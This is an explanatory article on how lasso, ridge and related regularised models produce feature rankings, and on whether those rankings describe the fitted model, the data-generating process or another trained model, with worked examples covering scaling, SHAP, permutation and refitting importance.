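# Whether feature rankings from regularised and sparse models explain what a trained model relies on

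## Regularised models and the three things a ranking may be about

Regularisation fits a statistical model while penalising large coefficients, which are the numbers by which the model multiplies its inputs. Researchers use it when a dataset has many possible predictors, sometimes more predictors than records. Some forms, especially the lasso, set most coefficients to exactly zero. Researchers often order the remaining features by coefficient size and read the resulting feature ranking as an account of what matters. People have used such rankings to name predictors of suicide and civil war, and more recently to describe what a trained AI system computes. Whether a ranking supports these uses depends on whether the reader takes it to describe the model it came from, the world that produced the data, or some other trained model.

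### Linear and logistic models

A feature is a recorded property of each case, and the outcome is the thing to predict. The software library scikit-learn has a worked example, scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, with 534 people from the 1985 Current Population Survey in the United States. The features include years of education, years of work experience, age and union membership, and the outcome is the hourly wage (strictly, its logarithm). A linear model predicts the outcome with a weighted sum:

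prediction = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

The x's are one person's feature values, the β's are the coefficients, and β₀, the intercept, is a starting value that everyone shares. Fitting the model means choosing the β's that bring the predictions closest to the recorded outcomes. In the ordinary method, least squares, this means minimising the sum of the squared errors.

Each coefficient gives the change in the prediction when its feature rises by one unit *and the other features stay fixed*. In the wage data, older people earn more on the whole, but the coefficient on age in scikit-learn's nearly unpenalised model is negative (−0.031) because it compares people of different ages with the same education and experience.

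For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient dies, analysts mostly use a logistic model. It has the same weighted sum, but the sum is now the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". A patient whose sum is −3 has a predicted risk of 4.7%. If one more feature adds 0.7 to the sum, the odds double and the risk becomes 9.1%. Fitting now minimises a different measure of error, the negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to what happened. If an event occurs, a prediction of 90% adds about 0.1 to this error, and a prediction of 10% adds 2.3.

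### The penalties

Ordinary fitting breaks down when the features outnumber the records, since infinitely many sets of coefficients then fit the data equally well. According to the documentation of glmnet, a standard software package for these models, logistic regression behaves wildly even when the number of features merely comes close to the number of records. The remedy is to add a penalty to the error and minimise the total:

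- ridge: error + λ × ½ Σ βⱼ²
- lasso: error + λ × Σ |βⱼ|
- elastic net: error + λ × [ (1 − α) × ½ Σ βⱼ² + α × Σ |βⱼ| ]

For a linear model with N records, "error" here is the sum of squared errors divided by 2N. For a logistic model it is the average negative log-likelihood. The sums in the penalty run over the features and leave out the intercept. The penalty strength λ sets how strongly large coefficients are penalised, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture. The elastic net is ridge regression at α = 0 and the lasso at α = 1. *Elastic Net Regularization Paths for All Generalized Linear Models* (Tay, Narasimhan and Hastie, 2021) extends the method to counts and other kinds of outcome by changing the error term and keeping the same penalty.

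The lasso produces exact zeros and ridge does not because their penalties behave differently near zero. This can be seen with a single feature that is scaled to unit variance, is uncorrelated with the rest, and would get the coefficient z from plain least squares. As its coefficient starts to move from zero towards z, the error falls at a rate of |z| and the lasso penalty rises at a rate of λ. If |z| is smaller than λ, the penalty rises faster than the error falls, so the coefficient stays at zero. The ridge penalty is a square, which is flat at zero, so a small enough first step adds almost nothing to the penalty and always lowers the total. *Coordinate descent algorithms for lasso penalized regression* (2008) makes the same point by noting that |b| is much bigger than b² for small b. At b = 0.01, it is a hundred times bigger.

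Working this out gives simple formulas. The lasso moves z towards zero by λ and stops at zero, an operation known as soft-thresholding. Ridge divides z by 1 + λ. The elastic net does both, with a threshold of λα and a divisor of 1 + λ(1 − α). With λ = 0.2:

| Least-squares coefficient | Ridge | Elastic net (α = 0.5) | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
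| 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Every column ranks the features in the same order, apart from ties at zero, but the relative sizes of the coefficients can differ. The top feature's coefficient is 2.7 times the next largest under least squares and six times under the lasso, only because the lasso shrinks both by 0.2. So even in this easy case, the size of a lasso coefficient depends partly on λ.

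With many features, the software applies the same step to one coefficient at a time. As *Pathwise coordinate optimization* (2007) describes, the algorithm computes the simple least-squares coefficient on the part of the outcome that the other coefficients leave unexplained, then thresholds and shrinks that coefficient. It cycles through the features until the coefficients stop changing. Each coefficient therefore depends on which other features are in the model, and when features are correlated, the ranking can change too.

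Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, consider penalties equal to the coefficient's absolute size raised to some power. Such a penalty can set coefficients to exactly zero, deleting their features, only if the power is 1 or less. The minimisation is convex (shaped like a bowl, so a computer can find the bottom by going downhill) only for powers of 1 or more. The lasso uses a power of 1, the only value that meets both conditions, which partly explains its popularity.

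### Putting features on one scale

A penalty on the size of coefficients depends on the features' units. If an analyst records height in metres rather than centimetres, its coefficient must be a hundred times larger to have the same effect, which makes the lasso penalty on it a hundred times larger too. Analysts usually deal with this by standardising, which means subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that one unit is one standard deviation for every feature.

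Scale matters for reading coefficients as well as for fitting them. In the wage model, the raw coefficient is −0.117 for not being a union member and 0.035 for experience, so a ranking by raw size puts union membership first. But experience varies by about twelve years from person to person, while union membership can only be 0 or 1. When scikit-learn multiplies each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation, the top three are age, experience and education. glmnet standardises features by default but always reports coefficients in the original units, so a ranking made by sorting its printed output by size still depends on those units.

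Standardising is only one convention for scaling features, though, and others give different models. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, fitted the lasso to four real datasets twice, once after standardising and once after dividing each feature by its largest absolute value, choosing λ by the same procedure both times. In the triazines dataset, the five features with the largest coefficients under the first scaling all had coefficients of zero under the second. In the housing dataset, only one of the top five dropped out.

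When features are standardised, the lasso tends to miss those that are rarely present. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is "yes" in a share q of the records. Larsson and Wallin show that, with uncorrelated features and no noise, the quantity that must exceed the lasso's threshold for the feature to be selected is proportional to its true effect times √(q(1 − q)). That square root is 0.5 for a feature present in half the records and about 0.1 for one present in 1% of them, so the rarer feature needs roughly five times the effect to be selected at the same λ. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation removes this disadvantage for the lasso but makes the estimates noisier. Any scaling makes some features easier to select than others, so choosing one involves a judgement about which features those should be.

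### Choosing λ

The lasso drops every feature when λ is large enough and keeps nearly all of them, including noise, when λ is near zero. Analysts usually choose λ by K-fold cross-validation, which *A Survey of Tuning Parameter Selection for High-dimensional Regression* (2019) describes step by step. They split the records into K parts, say five. For each λ in a grid (glmnet tries 100 values by default), they fit the model on four parts and measure its prediction error on the fifth, repeat this until each part has been the test set once, and average the five errors. They then pick the λ with the lowest average error. A common alternative is the largest λ whose error is within one standard error of that minimum, which tends to keep fewer features. In one of glmnet's own examples, the first rule keeps nine features and the second keeps eight.

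Both rules judge λ by how well the model predicts, not by whether it keeps the right features. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the best λ for prediction can select the wrong features, even in a case that favours the lasso. In their example, one feature is correlated with the outcome, and all the others are pure noise, independent of the outcome and of each other. λ is set to the value that is truly best for prediction, which cross-validation is meant to estimate. As the numbers of records and noise features grow, the probability that the lasso selects the wrong set goes to 1, because it includes noise features. A larger λ can recover the right set, under further assumptions about the data.

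The reason is that λ controls both which features stay in the model and how much their coefficients shrink. A λ high enough to exclude noise features also heavily shrinks the coefficients of relevant features, which hurts prediction, so the best λ for prediction is lower and lets some noise features in. *A critical review of LASSO and its derivatives for variable selection* (2020) likewise concludes that cross-validation is adequate for prediction but inconsistent for selection. The choice of λ can also be close to arbitrary. In simulations where the lasso kept very many features, *Safe preselection in lasso-type problems by cross-validation freezing* (2012) found error curves with two low points of almost equal depth that led to different sets of features, and other curves so flat near the bottom that no λ stood out.

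Researchers nonetheless treat the features a model selects as the relevant ones. *Structured penalized regression for drug sensitivity prediction* (Zhao and Zucknick, 2019) describes the lasso as a standard method for identifying the few truly relevant features by their nonzero coefficients. The paper states its assumption that only a few features are relevant. But if λ was chosen by cross-validation, the features with nonzero coefficients are the ones that helped prediction, and the claim that they are the relevant ones needs further support.

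### One ranking, three subjects

Suppose a hospital has records of 50,000 past admissions, with 300 features for each, and wants to predict which patients will die within a month of going home. An analyst fits a logistic lasso, and twelve features keep nonzero coefficients. In standardised units, the number of earlier admissions ranks first, a blood marker of kidney function second and age third. The software on the wards runs a different model trained on the same records. It uses boosted trees, which add up several hundred small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The analyst circulates the list of twelve features under the title "what drives mortality risk", but it is not obvious what the title refers to.

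The ranking may be about the lasso itself, the model whose features are ranked. It is then a claim about a formula whose coefficients anyone can inspect. It is still an open question whether the order of the coefficients, or of any other importance score computed from the model, is the order in which the lasso *relies* on its features, because "relies on" has several meanings that can give different orders.

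The ranking may instead be about the patients and what makes some of them die. Statisticians call this the data-generating process. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) defines it as the true functional relationship between features and outcome, which is known only for simulated data. The question is then whether a high rank is evidence that a feature is related to death among patients, and whether absence from the ranking is evidence that it isn't. scikit-learn's wage example warns against the second inference. The lasso there drops one of two correlated features, age and experience, because it adds little once the other is in the model, but the dropped feature may still be related to wages by itself. Inferring causes is a further step. If able people both stay in school longer and earn more at any level of schooling, the coefficient on education overstates how much an extra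 year of school would raise wages.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* how far these two readings can diverge. They used survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index. They then scored the features with two versions of Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for dividing credit among players. The version that breaks the statistical links between features gave body mass index a score of zero, which is correct about the model because the index isn't in its formula. The other version preserves those links and gave the index a positive share. That is reasonable as a description of the data, since body mass index carries information about the features in the formula.

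Which version worked better depended on the task. For a model of loan default, Chen and colleagues set each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values, one after another, and the predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from the version that keeps to the formula. They also took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of those genes. When the model was a lasso, the version that spreads credit across correlated genes recovered more of the 40.

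Better modelling does not remove the conflict. When a dataset holds a person's height in both centimetres and inches, the two columns carry identical information, but a model may use only one of them. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) bases a theorem on this. Even for a model that predicts perfectly, no score with the properties that Shapley-based methods demand can always give a feature the same importance in the model as in the data, except in a degenerate case. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) calls feature importance an artifact of the algorithm rather than a property of the system under study, which seems too strong. In the leukaemia experiment, both rankings of the lasso's genes beat a random order at finding the true ones, so they carried some information about the process, at least where the process was a simple sum that suited the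 model.

The third possible subject is the boosted-tree model, which is the one that affects patients. The lasso is then a stand-in, and the trees are the target model. The analyst computed the ranking without using the trees, but it is easy to read it as describing them because both models learned from the same records and may predict about equally well. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) compares four models trained on one Boston dataset and finds that SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, yields meaningfully different importances for each. Age might rank third in the lasso and have almost no effect in the trees, or the trees might use a combination of two drugs that no weighted sum of single features can express. The analyst therefore needs evidence beyond the shared training records to apply the lasso's ranking to the trees, and it remains to be settled which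 evidence would be enough.

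## How features are ranked from a fitted model

To rank the features in a fitted model, an analyst chooses a score, computes it for every feature and sorts the features by it. For linear and logistic models, the usual scores are the raw coefficient, the standardised coefficient, the order in which features enter the lasso as λ falls, and the average size of a feature's contribution to the predictions. These scores measure different things and can put the same features in opposite orders.

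A small example shows this. Suppose a fitted model is

prediction = β₀ + 0.9x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 2.0x₃

Here x₁ and x₂ are measurements with bell-shaped distributions and standard deviations of 1 and 3. The third feature, x₃, is a yes/no feature that is "yes" for 1% of people. A yes/no feature with a share q of "yes" has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)), which is about 0.0995 for x₃. The three features are uncorrelated.

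### Raw and standardised coefficients

The raw coefficient is the β in the formula. Its absolute size is how much the prediction changes when the feature rises by one unit. Ranking the features by this size gives the order x₃, x₁, x₂. This is a reasonable score when one unit means the same kind of thing for every feature, as with treatments that each patient either had or didn't have. Otherwise the order depends on the units. Recording x₂ in centimetres instead of millimetres would move it from last to first.

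Analysts can end up with this ranking by accident, because glmnet prints coefficients in the original units. Many other packages do the same, according to *adaptive rescaling*, a documentation page for the similar package ncvreg.

The standardised coefficient is the raw coefficient multiplied by the feature's standard deviation. It is 1.5 for x₂, 0.9 for x₁ and 0.199 for x₃, the reverse of the raw order. This score measures how much the prediction changes over a typical difference between people. Because the features are uncorrelated, the squares of the three scores add up to the variance of the predictions, and x₃ accounts for only 1.3% of it. *Feature Importance* (2023) shows that, for uncorrelated features, each square also equals the accuracy a linear model loses when an analyst withholds that feature.

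A standard deviation is an odd unit for a yes/no feature, though. A person either has x₃ or doesn't, and the difference is about ten standard deviations. Larsson and Wallin cite the statistician Andrew Gelman's argument that standardised coefficients give too much prominence to continuous features. They adopt a rule based on his work, under which switching a yes/no feature counts as much as a change of two standard deviations in a continuous one. Under this rule, x₂ scores 3.0, x₃ scores 2.0 and x₁ scores 1.8, so x₃ now ranks second.

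Larsson and Wallin add that analysts should, where possible, replace the number two with one based on knowledge of the particular data. Analysts who don't choose a number still use one implicitly, because if they leave yes/no features as 0 and 1 and standardise the rest, the lasso treats the two kinds evenly only if we assume that switching an evenly split yes/no feature is equivalent to a change of four standard deviations in a continuous one.

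### What the penalties do to the order

When features are standardised and uncorrelated, the error splits into a separate term ½(β − z)² for each feature, where z is its plain least-squares coefficient. Minimising each term plus its penalty gives the shrinkage rules from the previous section:

- lasso: β = sign(z) × max(|z| − λ, 0)
- ridge: β = z / (1 + λ)

Neither rule reorders the coefficients it keeps, so in this simple case the lasso only adds a cut-off to the least-squares ranking.

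If the least-squares coefficients match the example's formula, then at λ = 0.2 the lasso shrinks 1.5 to 1.3 and 0.9 to 0.7, and it sets the coefficient of x₃ to zero because it is 0.001 below the threshold. Ridge keeps all three features, with coefficients of 1.25, 0.75 and 0.17.

When features are uncorrelated, the lasso is guaranteed to preserve the order of coefficients only in standardised units. Converting a coefficient back to raw units means dividing by the feature's standard deviation, so the lasso subtracts λ divided by the standard deviation from each raw coefficient. At λ = 0.2 that is 0.2 for x₁, 0.07 for x₂ and 2.01 for x₃. If 2% of people had x₃ instead of 1%, the lasso would keep it, but its raw coefficient would fall from 2.0 to 0.57, below x₁ at 0.7. The lasso's raw ranking can therefore change with λ even without correlated features. Ridge avoids this problem because it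 divides every coefficient by the same number.

Ranking features by order of entry avoids choosing a single λ. The analyst starts with λ so large that every coefficient is zero, lowers it gradually and notes when each feature first gets a nonzero coefficient. A feature enters when λ drops below |z| in the lasso formula, so x₂ enters at 1.5, x₁ at 0.9 and x₃ at 0.199. When features are uncorrelated, this order is the same as the standardised ranking.

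The two can differ when features are correlated. The first feature to enter is always the one with the strongest simple correlation with the outcome, because no other feature is in the model yet. Its rank therefore reflects marginal association (association with the outcome, ignoring all other features). Later entries depend on what the earlier ones leave unexplained, so their ranks reflect a mixture that is harder to describe.

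Order of entry also depends on how the features are scaled. Larsson and Wallin scaled four real datasets in two ways, and in each dataset the first five features to enter differed between the scalings. In the w1a dataset, one of the most striking cases, the five largest coefficients after standardising were all between 1.4 and 1.8, close enough that their ranking could easily change. Under the other scaling, two of those five were zero and the other three ranged from 0.08 to 0.78.

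### Average contributions and linear SHAP

The scores so far describe a feature across the whole dataset. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, scores each feature's contribution to one person's prediction. It begins with the average prediction, reveals the person's feature values one at a time, and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. Since the size of a change can depend on which features were revealed earlier, SHAP averages each feature's change over every possible order.

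For a linear model with independent features, the order makes no difference. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives the proof. Before anyone reveals feature j, the model's expected output includes βⱼ times the feature's mean. Afterwards it includes βⱼ times the person's actual value, and nothing else has changed. The contribution is therefore

φⱼ = βⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)

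For someone who has x₃, is one standard deviation above average on x₁ and is average on x₂, x₃ contributes 1.98, x₁ contributes 0.9 and x₂ contributes 0.

If the features are dependent, revealing one also changes the expected values of the others, so the step includes parts of their coefficients too. This is how body mass index could get a positive share in Chen and colleagues' mortality model without appearing in its formula.

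To rank features for the whole dataset, the usual method is to average the absolute contributions over everyone:

mean absolute contribution = |βⱼ| × average of |xⱼ − mean of xⱼ|

This score is much like the standardised coefficient, but with the average distance from the mean in place of the standard deviation. For a bell-shaped feature, the average distance is about 0.8 standard deviations, so x₂ scores 1.20 and x₁ scores 0.72. For a yes/no feature, the average distance is 2q(1 − q), which is 0.0198 for x₃, so x₃ scores 0.04. The order is the same as for standardised coefficients, but x₂'s score is now 30 times x₃'s instead of 7.5 times.

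The two scores can also rank features in different orders. If a normally distributed feature has a standardised coefficient of 1.2 and an evenly split yes/no feature has one of 1.0, the first ranks higher by coefficient. Their mean absolute contributions are 0.96 and 1.0, so the second ranks higher by that score.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the SHAP formula for linear models matches the common intuition that a large coefficient on a suitably scaled feature is a sign of importance, and describes this as reasonable for models that add up separate effects. But a SHAP ranking of a linear model does not independently confirm the coefficient ranking, because both are calculated from the same coefficients. SHAP no longer matches the intuition when a model multiplies features together. If the output is the product of several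 independent features, each with a mean of zero, SHAP gives every feature an equal share of the output, whatever its value.

### Rankings for people and rankings for a population

In the example, x₃ contributes −0.02 for the 99% of people who don't have it and 1.98 for the 1% who do. It is the largest of the three contributions for about four in five of the people who have it, but an average over everyone hides this almost completely.

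| Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.0 | x₃, x₁, x₂ |
| Standardised coefficient | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.199 | x₂, x₁, x₃ |
| Standardised, lasso at λ = 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0 | x₂, x₁ |
| Two-standard-deviation rule | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 | x₂, x₃, x₁ |
| Mean absolute contribution, everyone | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.04 | x₂, x₁, x₃ |
| Mean absolute contribution, people with x₃ | 0.72 | 1.20 | 1.98 | x₃, x₂, x₁ |

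Suppose the data are the hospital's 50,000 admissions and x₃ is a rare clotting disorder that about 500 of the patients have. When the lasso deletes x₃, its predictions for those 500 are too low by 1.98 and its predictions for everyone else are too high by 0.02. Overall error hardly changes, so the deletion looks harmless by the standard used in cross-validation. An administrator who wants to know why predicted risk varies across the hospital can reasonably ignore the disorder, but a doctor treating one of the 500 patients who have it can't.

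Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) describe the same problem in *Explainable AI for Trees*, using a boosted-tree model of mortality fitted to data on 14,407 people with 79 features. They object to the standard bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values because it combines the size of an effect and the number of people affected into one number. When they plotted each person as a separate dot, many of the medical tests had long tails of people whose predicted risk rose sharply, so a feature could rank low overall and still be extremely important for particular individuals.

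The SHAP documentation page *beeswarm plot* says that the default order favours broad average effects over rare, large ones. It suggests sorting by the maximum absolute value to find features that matter greatly to individual people. Here, that would usually still rank x₃ below x₁ and x₂. In a sample of 1,000 people, the most extreme person on a bell-shaped feature is usually more than three standard deviations from the mean, which gives x₁ a maximum above 2.7 and x₂ one above 4.5, against 1.98 for x₃. The maximum also depends on one unusual person and tends to grow with the sample size. Averaging over the people who have the feature, as in the last row of the table, is closer to what the doctor needs.

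### Categories, odds ratios and logarithms

Several other choices can change a ranking, and they often look like mere formatting.

The ranking can depend on how the analyst codes a feature with more than two categories. In scikit-learn's wage data, occupation has six categories, and the model has a separate yes/no column for each. The raw coefficients for management (0.091) and service work (−0.091) are both smaller in size than the −0.117 for not being a union member. Another common coding leaves out one category and measures the others against it. If the analyst leaves out service work, the coefficient for management becomes 0.182, which ranks it above union membership. The predictions stay essentially the same because this model is nearly unpenalised. With a lasso, the predictions can change too, because the penalty then applies to differences from service workers.

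An analyst may want one score for occupation as a whole. A standard method is to square the category coefficients, add them up and take the square root. With the wage model's raw coefficients, occupation scores 0.156, again ahead of union membership. The score rises to 0.272 if service work is the omitted category, so the pooled score depends on the coding too. A feature with more categories also has more terms in its sum.

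In a logistic model, the odds ratio for a one-unit increase in a feature is e raised to the power of its coefficient. If the example were a logistic model, its odds ratios would be 2.5, 1.6 and 7.4. These have the same order as the raw coefficients and depend on units in the same way. For example, an odds ratio of 1.05 per year of age is 1.63 per decade. Sorting odds ratios from high to low also puts protective features, which have odds ratios below 1, at the bottom of the list even when their effects are strong. An odds ratio of 0.25 is a stronger effect than one of 3, because its reciprocal is 4.

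The change in risk implied by an odds ratio also depends on the person's starting risk. A one-unit increase in a feature with a coefficient of 2.0 raises a risk of 1% to about 7%, and a risk of 50% to 88%. SHAP contributions can be measured in log-odds or in probabilities. On the probability scale, features that vary mainly among people whose risk is near 50% get more weight, so the two scales can rank the same model's features differently.

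Taking the logarithm of a feature changes both its units and the shape of the relationship the model can fit. If five patients have blood marker levels of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the outcome rises by 1 with each doubling, the marker's raw coefficient is 1 with base-2 logarithms, 1.44 with natural logarithms and 0.24 with no logarithm. After standardising, the coefficient is 1.41 with either logarithm but 1.32 without one, because a straight line does not fit the untransformed data perfectly. Another feature with a standardised coefficient of 1.37 would therefore rank below the marker if the analyst took logs and above it otherwise.

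Taking the logarithm of the outcome changes what a model's coefficients mean, although it does not reorder a given set of them. scikit-learn's page describes the wage model's age coefficient as a fall of 0.031 dollars per hour for each year of age. The model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage, so the coefficient corresponds to a wage about 7% lower for each year.

If a model assumes the wrong shape for one feature's effect, the weights it gives other features can change too. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues used the features in their mortality data to simulate an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. They then made the effect of body mass index increasingly curved. Even at moderate curvature, a logistic lasso put weight on features that had no part in the outcome, presumably because those features were correlated with the part of the curve that a straight line missed.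 A ranking of that lasso's coefficients would still describe the lasso correctly, but it would include features that are irrelevant to the outcome.

### Which scores researchers report

Published studies use several of these scores, and what a score means often depends on how the data were prepared. In *Deriving Convergent and Divergent Metabolomic Correlates of Pulmonary Arterial Hypertension*, Alotaibi, Liu and colleagues (2023) searched 54,788 blood chemicals in 2,470 patients for those that distinguish two groups with a rare lung disease. For the lasso and the elastic net, they ranked chemicals by the absolute size of the coefficient, with λ chosen by cross-validation. They report taking logarithms of the measurements and scaling them, so the ranking compares typical differences in the logarithm of each chemical's level. Without this preparation, the ranking would depend on the units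 in which each chemical was measured.

Alotaibi and colleagues also compared the results with those of other methods. The lasso and the elastic net gave similar rankings, while a random forest (an average of many decision trees) gave a very different one, although the methods agreed on the chemicals at the very top. To combine the lists, they had to fill in ranks for chemicals that some methods left unranked. A lasso does not rank the features it deletes, so any ranks below the cut-off come from the analyst's rule, not the model.

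Hinkka, Lehto and colleagues (2017), in *Structural Feature Selection for Event Logs*, ranked features without using coefficients. They wanted to predict properties of business cases, such as whether a case would take more than a week, from records of the steps in each one. They noted that glmnet offers no way to sort features by importance, so they ran the lasso ten times and ranked features by how many runs kept them, a simple form of selection frequency. This avoids the problem of comparing coefficients in different units, but scaling still affects which features the lasso keeps. The score is also coarse, because ten runs allow only ten different counts above zero. With up to 1,864 features in their first dataset, ties were likely.

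*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a primer for clinical researchers by Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, calls standardised coefficients a straightforward measure of importance in linear models. For its logistic model of heart disease, it pools the coefficients of each feature's categories by the square-root method. Chest pain type and the slope of one segment of the heart trace ranked near the top. The pooling may have raised their ranks, because chest pain type has four categories and the slope has three. But pooling is unlikely to be the whole reason, since a random forest with a different importance score also ranked both features highly.

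The primer also says that the standardised coefficients can be interpreted as odds ratios, but they must first be exponentiated, and the result is an odds ratio per standard deviation rather than the odds ratio per unit that clinicians usually see. The pooled scores in its chart cannot be converted to odds ratios even this way. Squaring removes the signs, so a bar shows that a feature's categories differ in predicted risk but not which category has the higher risk.

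## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

All the scores in the previous section come from a model's coefficients. Whether a high score shows that the model relies on a feature depends on what "relies" means. It could mean that the prediction would change if someone changed the feature, or that the predictions would get worse without the feature. Readers often take it to mean that the feature is related to the outcome. A feature can meet one of these standards and completely fail another.

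### Defining importance by its absence

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define each kind of importance by the conditions under which a feature has none of it. Statisticians use null hypotheses in the same way, and it helps because "this feature has zero effect" is a more precise claim than "this feature is important". The table below follows their definitions but adds a row for permutation, which they discuss without defining it as a separate kind of importance.

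| Notion | A feature has none of it if |
|---|---|
| Functional reliance | changing its value, with the other inputs fixed, never changes the model's output |
| Loss-based reliance (permuting) | shuffling its values among the records does not increase the fitted model's error |
| Loss-based reliance (refitting) | the best model without it predicts as well as the best model with it |
| Marginal association | the outcome has the same distribution at every value of the feature |
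| Conditional association | the same holds once the other features are known |
| Causal effect | setting the feature to a different value would not change the outcome's distribution |

The first two rows are about one fitted model, while the last three are about the world and would make sense even if nobody had fitted a model. Refitting falls in between, because it depends on both the data and the kind of model the analyst chooses to fit.

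To compute a permutation score, an analyst measures a fitted model's error on test records, shuffles one column so that each record gets some other record's value for that feature, and measures the error again without refitting. The score is the increase in error. To compute a refitting score, the analyst deletes the column, fits a new model on the remaining features and compares the two models' errors on test records. Researchers often call this LOCO, for "leave one covariate out".

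Functional reliance can also be local, meaning that a model may depend on a feature for some patients and ignore it for others. This can't happen in a linear model, because each feature's slope is the same everywhere. In the boosted trees from the hospital example, the prediction is flat between the cut-off points where the trees split, so a score based on the slope at one patient's values would be zero for nearly every patient and feature, even if the trees depend heavily on the feature overall.

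### A feature with no signal of its own

Suppose a blood test is meant to measure z, the severity of a disease, but the reading also picks up a disturbance, η, which has nothing to do with the disease. A second test measures only the disturbance. The features and the outcome are then:

- x₁ = z + η
- x₂ = η
- outcome = z

Here z and η are independent, with means of 0 and variances of 1. The model x₁ − x₂ predicts the outcome perfectly, even though x₂ alone is useless for predicting it. A feature like x₂, which is unrelated to the outcome but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature, is called a suppressor.

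Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) give a medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. A disease marker has a different normal level in men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model that knows a patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees that the model puts weight on sex might wrongly conclude that one sex is at higher risk.

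The different notions of reliance give these results for the model x₁ − x₂:

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the model | 1 | −1 |
| Added squared error when permuted | 4 | 2 |
| Added squared error when refitted without it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with the outcome | 0.71 | 0 |
| Associated with the outcome once the other feature is known | yes | yes |
| Causal effect on the outcome | none | none |

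Shuffling x₂ replaces η with another patient's disturbance, η′. The prediction becomes z + η − η′, so the error is η − η′, with variance 2. Shuffling x₁ leaves an error that combines another patient's reading (variance 2), this patient's disturbance (variance 1) and this patient's severity (variance 1), for a total variance of 4. Both scores are larger than 1, the error of a model that ignores every input and always predicts the average. Permutation therefore measures how badly this particular model fails when a feature is wrong, rather than how useful the feature's information is.

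Refitting adjusts the model to the missing feature. Without x₁, the best prediction is the average, with an error of 1, and without x₂ it is half of x₁, with an error of 0.5.

For any linear model fitted by least squares, there are simple formulas for both scores:

- permuting: 2 × βⱼ² × (variance of xⱼ)
- refitting: βⱼ² × (variance of xⱼ that the other features cannot predict)

The first holds because shuffling changes each prediction by βⱼ times the difference between two unrelated values of the feature, and least-squares errors are uncorrelated with that change. The permutation score is twice the square of the standardised coefficient, so here a permutation ranking is always the same as a ranking by the size of the standardised coefficients, and reporting both adds no evidence. The refitting score can produce a different order because it counts only the part of a feature that the others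 don't duplicate. For x₂, that part is half of the variance, since x₁ also partly measures η.

The last row of the table is zero for both features because the disease affects the readings, but the readings don't affect the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about two similar examples. Changing x₁ would therefore not treat the disease, even though x₁ scores highest on every other measure.

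### When the notions agree

Raskutti and colleagues prove that some of these notions coincide under certain conditions.

Functional reliance and conditional association identify the same features if the model is exactly the rule that generates the outcome, the outcome has no random noise, and no feature is fully determined by the others. This also requires some smoothness. If z and η have bell-shaped distributions, the suppressor example meets these conditions, so x₂ matters under both notions.

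The agreement does not hold when features are redundant. If two columns are identical and the model averages them, changing either one alone changes the output, so the model functionally relies on both. But neither column adds information once the other is known. Permuting either column would increase the error, but refitting the model without it would not.

Refitting and conditional association coincide if the analyst's models are flexible enough to represent the truth and the error measure is sensitive to the outcome's whole distribution. Squared error fails the second condition because it detects only changes in the average outcome, so it would miss a feature that makes outcomes more variable without shifting their average. Raskutti and colleagues show why flexibility matters with an example in which x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, x₂ is the square of x₁, and the outcome equals x₂.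 Because x₁ determines x₂, x₂ has no conditional association with the outcome given x₁. But a linear model cannot square x₁, so it needs x₂ to predict the outcome. The lasso is a linear model, so it may rank a feature highly because the feature's relationship to the outcome is linear, even if the other features contain the same information.

Marginal association and causal effect coincide when the feature's values are assigned at random, as in a clinical trial. Otherwise, either can exist without the other, and conditional association is no better a guide to causes. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. Once blood pressure is in the model, knowing who took the drug doesn't help predict who will have a stroke, so the drug's conditional association with stroke is zero even though it prevents strokes.

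If a feature is independent of all the others and has no conditional association with the outcome, it has no marginal association either. But an independent feature can have a conditional association without a marginal one. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and the outcome is 1 if they land differently and 0 otherwise. Knowing one coin doesn't help predict the outcome, but the two together determine it. A linear lasso with enough data would keep neither coin, because no weighted sum of the two predicts better than the average outcome. A model that can represent the combination would depend completely on both.

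Raskutti and colleagues simulated ten kinds of data, each with 18 features, 12 of them noise. Permutation flagged the same features as two methods that examine only the model's function, which fits the formula above. When the real features came in nearly identical pairs, refitting gave little importance to any of them, since dropping one barely increased the error, and their scores were similar in size to those of the noise features. Refitting should in principle detect the features in data like the coin example, but it failed there too because the fitted models didn't estimate the combinations accurately enough. A relevant feature can therefore score zero because the model fits poorly.

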